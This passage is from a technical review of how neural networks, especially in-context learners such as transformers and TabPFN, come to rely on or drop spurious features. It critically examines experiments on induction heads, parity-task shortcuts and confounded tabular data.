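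With the technique, the initial plateau in the loss ended after about 3,000 steps in typical runs, instead of about 10,000. Final accuracy barely changed. The table gives minority-group accuracy for iNaturalist and worst-group accuracy for the other tests, with standard deviations across runs. All the models used permutation and balanced queries.

| Training data | Test data | Context examples | Without repeats | With repeats |
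|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | iNaturalist, unseen categories | 400 | 98.55 ± 0.23 | 98.61 ± 0.25 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds | 512 | 91.95 ± 1.20 | 92.17 ± 0.86 |
| Waterbirds-severe | Waterbirds-severe | 512 | 90.20 ± 2.65 | 90.59 ± 1.54 |
| iNaturalist | Waterbirds | 256 | 89.98 ± 1.35 | 91.08 ± 0.75 |
| iNaturalist | Waterbirds-severe | 256 | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.50 ± 0.20 |

When the test matched the training data, the gains were well within one standard deviation. On iNaturalist, the technique helped more without permutation, but by at most about 1 point. It did not fix the iNaturalist models' poor performance on Waterbirds-severe.

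This is weaker evidence against the induction-head explanation than it may seem. An iNaturalist run of 4 million sequences, in batches of 32, lasts 125,000 steps, so even the slower models left the plateau early in training. If leaving the plateau means that an induction head has formed, then the models in both columns have one, and the comparison shows only that forming it sooner doesn't help. Although the technique is named after induction heads, Harutyunyan and colleagues did not check whether any had formed. They didn't measure what any attention head attended to or disable any heads.

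Using repeated context images as queries is also poorly suited to teaching robustness. A repeated image matches itself in both bird and background, so the model gets the right label whichever feature it compares. The repeats also come from the correlated context, where only 10% of the images belong to minority groups. Replacing a quarter of the queries with repeats lowers the minority share of queries from 50% to 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%, which makes the background slightly useful again. Accuracy didn't fall, perhaps because a model can tell an exact repeat from a new image.

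On Waterbirds without permutation, models trained with the technique had 88.2% worst-group accuracy with four context examples and 86.5% with 512, so they were still classifying new images from their weights rather than their context. They may have learned to copy the labels of repeated images, but if so, they did not use this ability for anything else.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Reddy offers an account of why a plateau occurs at all. He trained a two-layer network on contexts of eight labeled items, with 32 possible labels. At first the network learned only to guess one of the labels in its context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped at the same moment that each label began to attend to the item before it and the query began to attend to the correct label.

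The jump is sudden because neither step is much use without the other. In Reddy's simplified model, $\beta_1$ is how strongly each label attends to the item before it, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the query attends to a matching record. With $N$ items in the context, the query's attention to the correct label is

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+N}.$$

For $N=8$, the attention is 6% when $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$ are both zero. Raising only $\beta_1$ to 5 leaves it at 6%, and raising only $\alpha$ to 10 brings it to 16%. Making both changes brings it to 99.9%. Strengthening either step therefore does little to reduce the training loss until the other has grown.

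The early guessing phase seems to help the circuit form. When Reddy put every label in each context exactly once, guessing a label from the context no longer improved accuracy, and only two of six runs learned to use the context properly. The two-label tasks in Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments resemble this case, because both labels appear in nearly every context. An exact copy is the simplest possible match, so repeated images may have shortened the plateau in those experiments by providing a different easy first step, though nobody has tested this.

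In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar task mathematically. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training changes a two-layer network in only 19 independent ways, whatever its size. In their experiments, only three of these changes grew large, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly faster. They also prove that the training time needed to form the head grows with the square of the context length, so a context four times as long needs about 16 times as much training.

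Both studies support the claim that forming an induction head can produce in-context learning. Neither tests robustness to spurious features, because the items in their tasks have none. The query always has a correct match in the context, and no competing feature makes a wrong item look similar to the query.

### Whether having the circuit is enough

A network can also contain induction heads without depending on them much. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in language models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added snippets to the training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a separator and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the natural text sequences, and the share fell steadily to zero. They trained models of each size with and without snippets, using the same amount of computation.

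In the two smaller model sizes, snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. Sabry and Belz describe the increase in induction-head activity as reliable, but at 1 billion parameters they measured higher early peaks in the model trained on natural text alone. The snippets had almost no effect on average scores on standard benchmarks. On 19 simple tasks that models must infer from examples, such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best when trained without snippets.

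They then disabled the strongest induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads disabled | Natural text: random heads disabled | With snippets: induction heads disabled | With snippets: random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
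| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Disabling induction heads hurt every model, so the heads contribute to in-context learning, but it hurt the models trained with snippets less. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced several interchangeable copying heads, so the model didn't depend on any single one. The smallest models' results are hard to interpret because disabling random heads improved accuracy by 17% in one case.

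The snippets, like Harutyunyan and colleagues' repeated images, reward exact copying and did not improve the final result much. The comparison is imperfect because the snippets replaced some natural text, and the models trained with them predicted ordinary text less well. Even so, it shows why a faster start to training is weak evidence of what a model relies on at the end. Finding a head that copies would not be enough to show what the model relies on either, since the model may not need that head.

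### A shortcut that competes with the circuit

In one setting, forming an induction head clearly stops a model from relying on a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a special trigger token appears twice. The model has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first.

In the training sequences, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the first pair and the second trigger. If this number is $\ell$, the second trigger is at position $T=2\ell+3$ and the answer is at position $\ell+2=(T+1)/2$. A model can therefore find the answer by position alone, without looking for the earlier trigger. The sequences below, with ★ as the trigger, show how the two methods come apart:

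| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | a | b | c | ★ | d | e | f | g | ★ |
| Test sequence | a | ★ | b | c | d | e | f | g | ★ |

In the training sequence, the induction head and the shortcut both give *d*. In the test sequence, the induction head finds the earlier trigger at position 2 and correctly gives *b*, but the shortcut still takes the token at position 5 and gives *d*.

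Kawata and colleagues prove that the variety of lengths in training determines which method a simple one-layer transformer learns. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with length $\ell$, they measure variety by the max-sum ratio,

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A low ratio means high variety. The ratio is 1 if every sequence has $\ell=3$, and 0.27 if $\ell$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8. When the ratio is below one threshold, the model learns to copy correctly for every spacing of the triggers. When it is above a second threshold, the model fails for some spacings. Both thresholds are proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, where $N_{\text{trg}}$ is the number of different trigger tokens.

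The ratio comes from the trained weights. For each length, the model learns a separate positional link, such as the one from position 9 to position 5, with a strength of about $q_\ell/\ell$. Every length also strengthens the same link between a trigger and the token after its earlier appearance, so these contributions add up. More varied lengths therefore divide the positional signal among more links without weakening the induction signal. Adding trigger tokens has the opposite effect because it divides the induction signal among them.

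Longer sequences make the induction head easier to learn but take more compute to process. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/10, although the theory fixes it only up to a constant. If all lengths from 1 upwards are equally common, training needs lengths up to 12,367 to bring the ratio down to 0.1. If the lengths start at 10, 10 to 26 is enough. Kawata and colleagues also work out which mixture meets the threshold with the least compute, given that the compute for a sequence grows roughly with the square of its length. That mixture uses only lengths from 1 to 10, with each length's share proportional to the length.

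The proof assumes a single training step for each of the network's two weight matrices, and the input already identifies the token before each position. To test whether the result depends on these simplifications, Kawata and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer in the standard way and without this extra information. More varied lengths again improved accuracy on new spacings and reduced positional errors, though the transition was less sharp.

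### Which feature the match compares

Matching on content lets a model avoid a positional shortcut, because a token's position is separate from its content. It does not help the model avoid a shortcut based on the background of a bird photograph, which is part of the image's content.

In Reddy's model, the match is the inner product of the query's content with the content of a stored item. Take the simplified embeddings from the analysis of Waterbirds, in which the bird has a signal of size $\beta$ and the background a signal of size $\sigma$. For a query that shows a waterbird on land, the scores without noise are:

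| Context image | Score | Small background signal (β = 2, σ = 1) | Large background signal (β = 1, σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | β² + σ² | 5 | 5 |
| Waterbird on water | β² − σ² | 3 | −3 |
| Landbird on land | σ² − β² | −3 | 3 |
| Landbird on water | −β² − σ² | −5 | −5 |

If the context contains no waterbirds on land, the best match is a waterbird on water when the background signal is small and a landbird on land when it is large. When the background signal is large, strengthening the match makes things worse because the head attends even more strongly to the wrong image.

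But if the context does contain waterbirds on land, they have the highest score whichever signal is larger. This gives the induction-head explanation its best case, since a head could then classify minority examples correctly without ignoring the background at all. In the Waterbirds contexts, there are nine landbirds on land for each waterbird on land. Attention grows exponentially with the score, multiplied by the match strength $\alpha$. Leaving aside the images on water, which get little attention when the background signal is large, the waterbirds win if

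$$e^{2\alpha\beta^2}>9,$$

or $\alpha\beta^2>1.1$. The size of the background signal has dropped out. A strong enough match simply finds the rare examples that resemble the query in both respects. This is how 1-NN copes fairly well with Waterbirds-severe when the context is long.

Results on short contexts show that the trained models do more than compare the original embeddings. When a context has so few Waterbirds-severe examples that it probably includes no minority images, an induction head that compared those embeddings would follow the background almost every time, as 1-NN does. The models trained with permutation and balanced queries mostly did not. If the balanced-query model uses an induction head, training must have changed what the head compares.

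How training did this is less obvious, because permutation prevents the model from learning which dimensions describe the bird. Muşat and colleagues prove that if rotating all the items leaves the training distribution unchanged, the learned match gives every direction equal weight. Permutation is a weaker symmetry, but a similar argument applies. For a match between two embeddings $x$ and $z$, it allows only scores of the form

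$$a\,(x\cdot z)+b\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The second term could help to discount the background only if the added background vector noticeably changed the sum of an embedding's entries. Otherwise the model probably reduces the background signal before the match takes place, using the context to find it. An induction head needs only two layers, and these transformers have six, so there is room for such a step. But Muşat and colleagues' theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, and nobody has looked for this step in the trained models.

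### What varied data can teach the match

Induction heads could still explain the result if the training data also influence which features the heads compare. In Kawata and colleagues' analysis, training strengthens the links that lead to correct answers, and varied data weaken the links that work only in some sequences. The same process could teach a head to compare birds instead of backgrounds.

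Balanced queries are the kind of data that would do this. Suppose a model picks a random context image with the same background as the query and copies its label. In ordinary training, the background agrees with the label in 90% of the queries and 90% of the context images, so the copied label is right with probability

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%.$$

With balanced queries, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, no better than guessing. Copying from an image of the same kind of bird is always right under both methods.

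This reply is plausible and fits the CelebA results, where balanced queries made the permuted models far more robust. But under this reply, the robustness comes from the data. The ordinary CelebA models also used their contexts, and whatever circuit they used to do so did not make them robust.

Models trained on varied data also learn only the kind of independence they need to fit those data. The varied lengths in Kawata and colleagues' training data make a model independent of trigger positions, but their test sequences used the same trigger tokens as the training sequences. Similarly, the iNaturalist models handled new grafts but not Waterbirds-severe.

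Two experiments would better separate the effect of induction heads from the effect of the training data. One would repeat images but draw the remaining queries with the same correlation as the context. If induction heads alone produce robustness, models trained this way should also be robust. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the technique is impossible in ordinary training, which has no separate queries to replace. However, correlated queries could take the same positions in the sequence as balanced ones.

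The other experiment would measure attention directly. When the model classifies a waterbird on land, an experimenter could compare an induction head's attention to the labels of waterbirds on water with its attention to the labels of landbirds on land. A head that has learned to compare birds should attend more to the waterbird labels, and disabling it should lower accuracy on the minority groups. If the head attends more to the landbird labels and the model still answers correctly, the robustness must come from something else.

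## Small transformers that drop a shortcut after learning it

Ordinary training on Waterbirds-severe left models partly reliant on the background. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report the opposite effect in small transformers. The stronger the correlation in training, the more often the models abandoned a spurious feature they had first relied on. This was in-weights learning, since each input was a single problem with no solved examples in context and the rule never changed. The experiments can't show directly what an in-context learner would do, but they suggest how correlated data might, without balanced queries, teach a model to disregard a feature.

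### The parity task

Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is the parity of their sum (whether it is even or odd), and the shortcut is the parity of the largest number.

| Sequence | Sum (label) | Largest number (shortcut) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 14, 6, 5 | 36, even | 14, even | Agree |
| 3, 8, 14, 6, 4 | 35, odd | 14, even | Conflict |

Changing any of the five numbers by one flips the label, so the model needs all five to get the label right. The sum always gives the correct label, unlike the shape in the blurry animal photographs, so a model that can compute the sum no longer needs the shortcut.

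Chou and Hoang trained models for 15,000 passes over 16,384 sequences, in which the shortcut agreed with the label 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information. Every 100 passes, they tested the models on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut disagreed with the label, so following it would score 0%. A run counted as a success if the model got all 2,048 right in any test. The table gives the percentage of successes among 30 runs, each with a different random seed.

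| Model | 50% agree | 70% agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Two layers, one head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

At 90%, the models quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on agreeing sequences, while their accuracy on conflicting ones fell close to zero. Nearly all the one-layer models stayed there. In most of the two-layer runs, accuracy on conflicting sequences later rose to 100%, with the rise starting from a few hundred to over 10,000 passes into training.

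The result was similar when the shortcut was the parity of the first number. Models with two layers and two heads succeeded in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs, and those with one layer and one head in 3%, 23% and 7%.

Chou and Hoang also used three classes. The label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the shortcut is the remainder when the first or largest number is divided by 3. An uninformative shortcut now agrees with the label a third of the time.

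| Shortcut | Model | 15% agree | 33% agree | 50% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | One layer, one head | 23 | 37 | 37 |
| First number | Two layers, two heads | 93 | 0 | 90 |
| Largest number | One layer, one head | 27 | 7 | 50 |
| Largest number | Two layers, two heads | 27 | 3 | 17 |

Imbalance in either direction helped the two-layer models when the shortcut was the first number. The effect was much weaker when the shortcut was the largest number, and a one-layer model did best in that case, so deeper models do not always do better.

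Training on balanced data can also succeed. When the numbers in the original parity task were limited to 0 through 10, models with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs at every level of agreement. This range allows only 161,051 possible sequences. The training set can cover about 10% of them, compared with 0.5% of the 3.2 million sequences possible in the original task.

### Shortcut saturation

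Chou and Hoang propose a mechanism that they call shortcut saturation:

1. The shortcut is easy, so the model soon classifies agreeing examples correctly and with high confidence.
2. The loss on these examples approaches zero, so their gradients nearly vanish.
3. The model keeps misclassifying the conflicting examples, which go on producing large gradients.
4. The conflicting examples come to dominate the updates. If the model has enough capacity, they push it to build a circuit that computes the sum.

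To test this, they measured the gradients from equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting examples. At the end of training with 90% agreement, the gradient from the conflicting examples was 8.8 times as large as that from the agreeing ones in models with one layer and one head, and 16.8 times as large in models with two layers and two heads. With balanced data, the ratio was about 1 for both model sizes.

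However, agreeing examples are nine times as common in the training data, which offsets most of this difference. With cross-entropy loss, an example's pull on the model's output is proportional to the probability that the model gives the wrong label. A model that uses only the shortcut minimises its loss by trusting it with 90% confidence, which leads to the following totals:

| | Agreeing | Conflicting |
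|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability on wrong label, before training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total pull, before training | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Probability on wrong label, shortcut learned | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total pull, shortcut learned | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The conflicting examples' share of the pull rises from a tenth to a half, so they match the agreeing examples but don't dominate them.

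In fact, any model that has stopped learning should show a ratio close to 9. If $g_a$ and $g_c$ are the average gradients from agreeing and conflicting examples, then, leaving weight decay aside, training settles where

$$0.9\,g_a+0.1\,g_c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_c=-9\,g_a.$$

The two gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1. The trapped one-layer, one-head models come close, with a ratio of 8.8 and a similarity of −0.98. At 70% agreement, the same reasoning gives a ratio of 2.3, and the measured ratio was 2.4.

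The higher ratio in the two-layer models might mean that conflicting examples dominated. But it comes from the end of training, when most of these models had already learned the sum, and it varied widely between runs (standard deviation 12.7). The ratio just before accuracy on conflicting sequences starts to rise would be more informative.

Gradient conflict alone does not explain the outcomes either. In the two-layer, two-head models at 90% agreement, the final gradient similarity averaged 0.10 in runs that learned the sum and −0.65 in the others, so the conflict had largely disappeared in the successful runs. With balanced data, however, it disappeared in 28 of 30 runs, and no run learned the sum.

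The three-class results are also a problem for saturation. If the first number agrees with the label 50% of the time, a model that uses only this number should be 50% confident in it, which gives a loss of 0.69 on agreeing examples, compared with 1.10 for guessing. At 15% agreement, the best shortcut-only predictor has its lowest loss on disagreeing examples, at 0.86. Neither loss is close to zero, yet these settings produced the highest success rates.

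Theoretical work supports parts of the mechanism but not the conclusion. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), progress on majority examples always slows early in training, while progress on minority examples can speed up if the spurious feature is strong. But *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, learning the shortcut multiplies the gradient towards the core feature by $4r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of agreeing examples. When 90% of examples agree, this factor is 0.36, which matches the fall in total pull from 0.5 to 0.18 in the table above.

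In Qiu and colleagues' experiments on parity tasks, networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious correlation was stronger. These networks, which had no attention, eventually learned the core feature even at 99% agreement, but they kept a representation of the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that in a related task a sufficiently strong shortcut suppresses the core feature for as long as it would take to learn that feature alone.

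### What changes in the attention heads

Chou and Hoang also tracked how strongly attention heads favoured larger numbers. At 70% and 90% agreement, every architecture developed a head that ranked the numbers almost perfectly by size, with a peak correlation of at least 0.95. At 90%, the correlation was still 0.97 at the end of training in the trapped one-layer, one-head models but fell to 0.68 in the two-layer, two-head models. In the two-layer, two-head runs that succeeded, the largest number received 22% of the attention at the end of training, compared with 62% in those that failed. With balanced data, no strong shortcut head formed.

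This shows that successful models stopped singling out the largest number, but not that stopping caused their success. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers on bracket sequences that fitted two rules, one based on counting and one on nesting. Attention patterns predicted which rule a model would apply to new sequences, but some heads with a nesting pattern worked against the nesting rule. One-layer models never learned that rule, which gives some independent support for the role of depth.

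Chou and Hoang disabled heads to find "robust" ones, which help on both agreeing and conflicting examples. Such heads formed in 23 of the 30 balanced runs with two layers and two heads, but none of those runs succeeded, so having a robust head is not enough for a run to succeed.

### The shortcut as a first step towards the sum

Another possible explanation is that the shortcut teaches the model something it needs for the sum. Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the numbers doesn't help predict the label. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews theoretical work that traces the difficulty to this lack of simpler correlations, along with a proof that networks can learn parity when the inputs are not uniformly distributed. The balanced task has almost no simpler correlations for the model to learn first. With 90% agreement, the shortcut provides a strong training signal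 for telling even numbers from odd ones, which the model can reuse to compute the sum.

Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this explanation. They scored how well each head's output separated even numbers from odd ones, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. In the two-layer, two-head models at 90% agreement, the score was already 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest, and 0.86 when the models succeeded. In the balanced models, it stayed near 0.29. The three-class results fit too, because any departure from one-third agreement makes it useful to learn the remainders of individual numbers. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the shortcut and the core feature used separate inputs, so learning one did not help with learning the other.

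Other researchers have made sums of this kind easier to learn by changing the training data, without adding a shortcut. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) reports that a different data distribution and loss raised a transformer's accuracy at adding 16 numbers modulo 257 from 1.3% to 99.8%. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting more zeros in the training sequences helps because fewer numbers affect the answer.

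A shortcut unrelated to parity would distinguish between the two explanations. For example, the first number could be above 9 in 90% of the sequences with an odd sum and in 10% of those with an even sum. This shortcut should saturate just as easily, but models would learn nothing about even and odd numbers from it. If they still learned the sum more often than with balanced data, that would be good evidence for saturation.

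### Conflicting examples and weight decay

Even at 90% agreement, the training set contains about 1,638 conflicting sequences. Without them, the sum and the shortcut would fit the data equally well, so the loss would not favour the sum. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) includes a similar case in an image experiment. A network was trained on images from ten classes with coloured borders added, then tested on images without borders. Its accuracy was 78.2% when the colour matched the class in half of the training images, 58.5% when it matched in 95% of them, and 10.2%, about chance, when it always matched. Each increase in correlation made the network less robust, so Chou and Hoang's result does not hold for every task.

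Truong and Truong argue that networks abandon shortcuts because of weight decay, which shrinks their weights during training. They claim that shortcuts require larger weights than the correct solution, though at one point they assume the reverse. Chou and Hoang's results fit this explanation poorly. When they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs still succeeded at 90% agreement, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance. Only six runs (20%) learned the sum and kept it. Some runs at 0.1 also relapsed, so the 77% success rate overstates how many models were robust at the end of training.

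### Differences between seeds

With 90% agreement, 23 of the two-layer, two-head runs succeeded and seven failed, despite having the same architecture and settings. A random seed can set a model's starting weights, the order of its training examples or both. Chou and Hoang did not separate these effects, so the failures don't show that some models started with worse weights.

Data order alone can change the outcome of training. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image networks that started from identical weights and differed only in how the training data were batched. In two setups, the runs still split into a group that did well on new kinds of image and a group that did much worse. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reviews earlier work that found starting weights and data order contributed equally to differences between runs.

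Starting weights and data order can also interact. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new task. Accuracy on combinations of cities absent from fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. They also paired the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with a different data order, or how well its data order would do with different starting weights.

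The same crossed design would work for the parity task. If starting weights matter by themselves, models with certain starting weights should succeed with most data orders. Such weights could only have made the shortcut easier to abandon, not given the model an initial preference for the sum, because the two-layer models at 90% agreement learned the shortcut first. The known biases of random weights towards certain outputs don't explain how starting weights would have this effect.

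### An in-context version

Harutyunyan and colleagues found that ordinary training on one task leads to in-weights learning, so an in-context version would need a rule that changes between sequences. Each context could contain lists of numbers, each labelled with the parity of the sum of the numbers at a few hidden positions. The shortcut could be the parity of the number at one of those positions. Both the hidden positions and the one used for the shortcut would change from one context to the next. The model would have to use the labelled lists to find the right positions, and we could test whether it did by giving it wrong labels in the context.

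Each context would also need at least one conflicting example, which is enough to rule out the shortcut because the labels contain no errors. With 20 examples and 90% agreement, 12% of contexts would contain none, and no learner could distinguish the rule from the shortcut in those contexts.

The experimenter should vary the correlation separately in the context and in the queries, since only the queries determine whether using the shortcut lowers the training loss. They should keep the variety of rules fixed, because Kawata and colleagues showed that variety alone can determine whether a transformer learns a shortcut. Testing the model regularly during training on queries where the shortcut conflicts with the rule would show whether it first follows the shortcut and later drops it. If it does, moving the shortcut to positions where it never appeared in training would show whether the model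 learned to find shortcuts from the context or only to ignore familiar ones.

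## Learners pretrained on confounded synthetic data

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers planted the spurious feature themselves. In real data, such a feature often comes from a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. Suppose poorer patients tend to go to an older hospital ward with a badly calibrated scanner, and poverty also slows recovery. The scanner's errors will correlate with slow recovery, although replacing the scanner would not help anyone recover. Poverty is a hidden confounder if the hospital's data don't record it.

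Some in-context learners train on millions of synthetic tables, many of which probably contain hidden confounders. If exposure to spurious features were enough to teach a model to ignore them, these learners should be good at it.

### How TabPFN is pretrained

TabPFN is a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows as its context and predicts the missing labels of other rows. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe a version trained on about 100 million synthetic tables. They generate each table as follows:

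1. Draw its general properties, such as its size and number of features.
2. Draw a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects.
3. For each row, feed random noise into the graph's starting points and pass it along the arrows. Each arrow applies a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise.
4. Choose random points in the graph as the features and the target, and record their values.

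They then hide the target in some of the rows and train the transformer to predict it from the rest of the table.

The points that step 4 leaves out still influence the recorded ones, so a table can easily contain a hidden confounder. The loss is lowest for a model that makes the Bayesian prediction

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\psi)\,p(\psi\mid x,D)\,d\psi,$$

where $D$ is the labelled rows, $x$ is the features of the new row and $\psi$ is a causal model that could have produced the table. The prediction averages over these causal models, giving more weight to the ones that fit the data better.

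Although the tables come from causal models, the training task is ordinary prediction. The hidden targets come from the same causal model as the labelled rows, so a confounded feature is as informative about the targets as it is about the labels in the context. Two causal graphs can produce identical tables, one because the feature causes the outcome and the other because a hidden common cause affects both the feature and the outcome. The two graphs then give the same prediction for the next row, so pretraining never rewards TabPFN for telling them apart.

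### A confounded context

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, tested what TabPFN does with a confounded context. In their simulated hospitals, each patient's record contains a health signal $C$, an equipment artefact $S$ and some noise. A hidden factor $U$, such as demographics, affects both the artefact and recovery $Y$. In simplified form,

$$S=\beta_S U+\text{noise}+\mu_e,\qquad Y=C+\beta_Y U+\text{noise},$$

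where $\mu_e$ is the calibration offset of hospital $e$. Changing $S$ would not change $Y$, but $S$ helps to predict $Y$ because it carries information about $U$.

To measure reliance on the artefact, they replaced a patient's $S$ with a value from another hospital and recorded how much the prediction changed. They did the same for $C$ and divided the first change by the second. For ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, they derived a formula for this ratio. With a weak penalty, it is approximately

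$$1.5\times\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(C,Y)}.$$

The factor of 1.5 comes from the difference in offsets between hospitals, so even a learner that gave both signals equal weight would have a ratio of 1.5. For covariances of 0.7 and 0.3, the formula predicts a ratio of 3.5, and the measured ratio was 3.6 for ridge regression and 5.8 for TabPFN. A higher ratio means more reliance on the artefact, and TabPFN's was higher than ridge regression's in only 15 of 64 settings, mostly those where the artefact was a strong predictor.

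A larger context increased reliance on the artefact when the artefact was the better predictor, raising TabPFN's ratio from 3.14 to 4.95. When the artefact was weak, a larger context lowered the ratio from 0.86 to 0.60. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, for ridge regression, no penalty removes the reliance entirely. As with the landscape in the blurry animal photographs, relying on the artefact is correct when the query comes from the same source as the context.

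### Swapping the artefact

Since TabPFN's weights are fixed, Vlontzos and colleagues changed the context. For each labelled patient, their S-swap method adds a copy with the same health signal and outcome but an artefact from a different hospital. A simpler alternative, stratification, draws equal numbers of patients from each training hospital. The table shows the reliance ratio and the prediction error at new hospitals for covariances of 0.7 and 0.3.

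| Context | Ridge: ratio | Ridge: error | TabPFN: ratio | TabPFN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.560 | 5.146 | 5.777 | 3.486 |
| Stratified | 1.272 | 3.449 | 2.170 | 3.176 |
| S-swap | 0.926 | 3.387 | 0.067 | 3.539 |

S-swap almost eliminated TabPFN's reliance on the artefact, reducing the average effect of changing it from 1.891 to 0.053. The average effect of changing the health signal rose from 0.144 to 1.347, so TabPFN did not simply become insensitive to its inputs. However, its error at new hospitals rose slightly.

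There are two plausible but untested reasons why the error didn't fall. First, the equations change the offset between hospitals but keep the link between $U$, $S$ and $Y$. A learner that could correct for the offset could therefore still use the artefact at a new hospital, and ignoring it loses this information. Second, each copied patient has exactly the same health signal and outcome as the original. This could make the health signal look like a perfect predictor of recovery, so TabPFN may give it too much weight.

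The benefit of stratification is also hard to interpret. Vlontzos and colleagues describe the standard context as 64 patients drawn uniformly from all the training hospitals, which should already give a fairly even mix. But the standard ratios are identical to those from their earlier experiment, where the default was 300 patients from one hospital. If the standard results come from that experiment, the standard and stratified contexts differ in the number of patients and hospitals as well as the sampling method.

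They also tried S-swap on measurements of 16,382 pancreatic cells from five sequencing technologies, estimating the artefact from differences between the technologies. The reliance ratio fell from 3.4 to 0.4, but the error on new data rose from 1.74 to 9.12. They attribute the increase in error to the swapped examples, which don't resemble data from any real technology. A simpler explanation may lie in how they created the confounding, which was by adding a multiple of the estimated artefact to the outcome. If they made the test outcomes in the same way, the artefact was a real cause of those outcomes, and a model that ignored it would predict them less accurately.

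### Tests on real tables

Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, report more favourable results. They added a spurious feature to four real datasets and changed its relationship with the label at test time. In training, the feature was centred on 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. In the test data, it was centred on −1 for positive cases and still on 0 for negative ones. Accuracy after the change was as follows:

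| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Bank | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Adult | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Law | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

They conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations and treat Law as an anomaly, which they attribute to imbalances in its labels and sensitive attributes. But the design of the test explains much of the pattern. A model that relies on the planted feature will label nearly everyone negative, because the feature is low for both classes in the test data. Its accuracy will be close to the share of negative cases. About 76% of people in the census data behind Adult are in the negative class (income of $50,000 or less), so the scores of 74% to 77% are weak evidence of robustness. TabPFN's score of 21% on Law suggests that it followed the planted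 feature almost completely.

Heart is the best evidence for TabPFN, but even there its lead over logistic regression may partly reflect how the models handle unusual values. If the classes are equally common and the planted feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, a logistic model that uses only this feature would give odds of about 7 to 1 against a positive label at a value of 0, and about 400 to 1 at −1. A random forest doesn't extrapolate like this, and TabPFN may not either.

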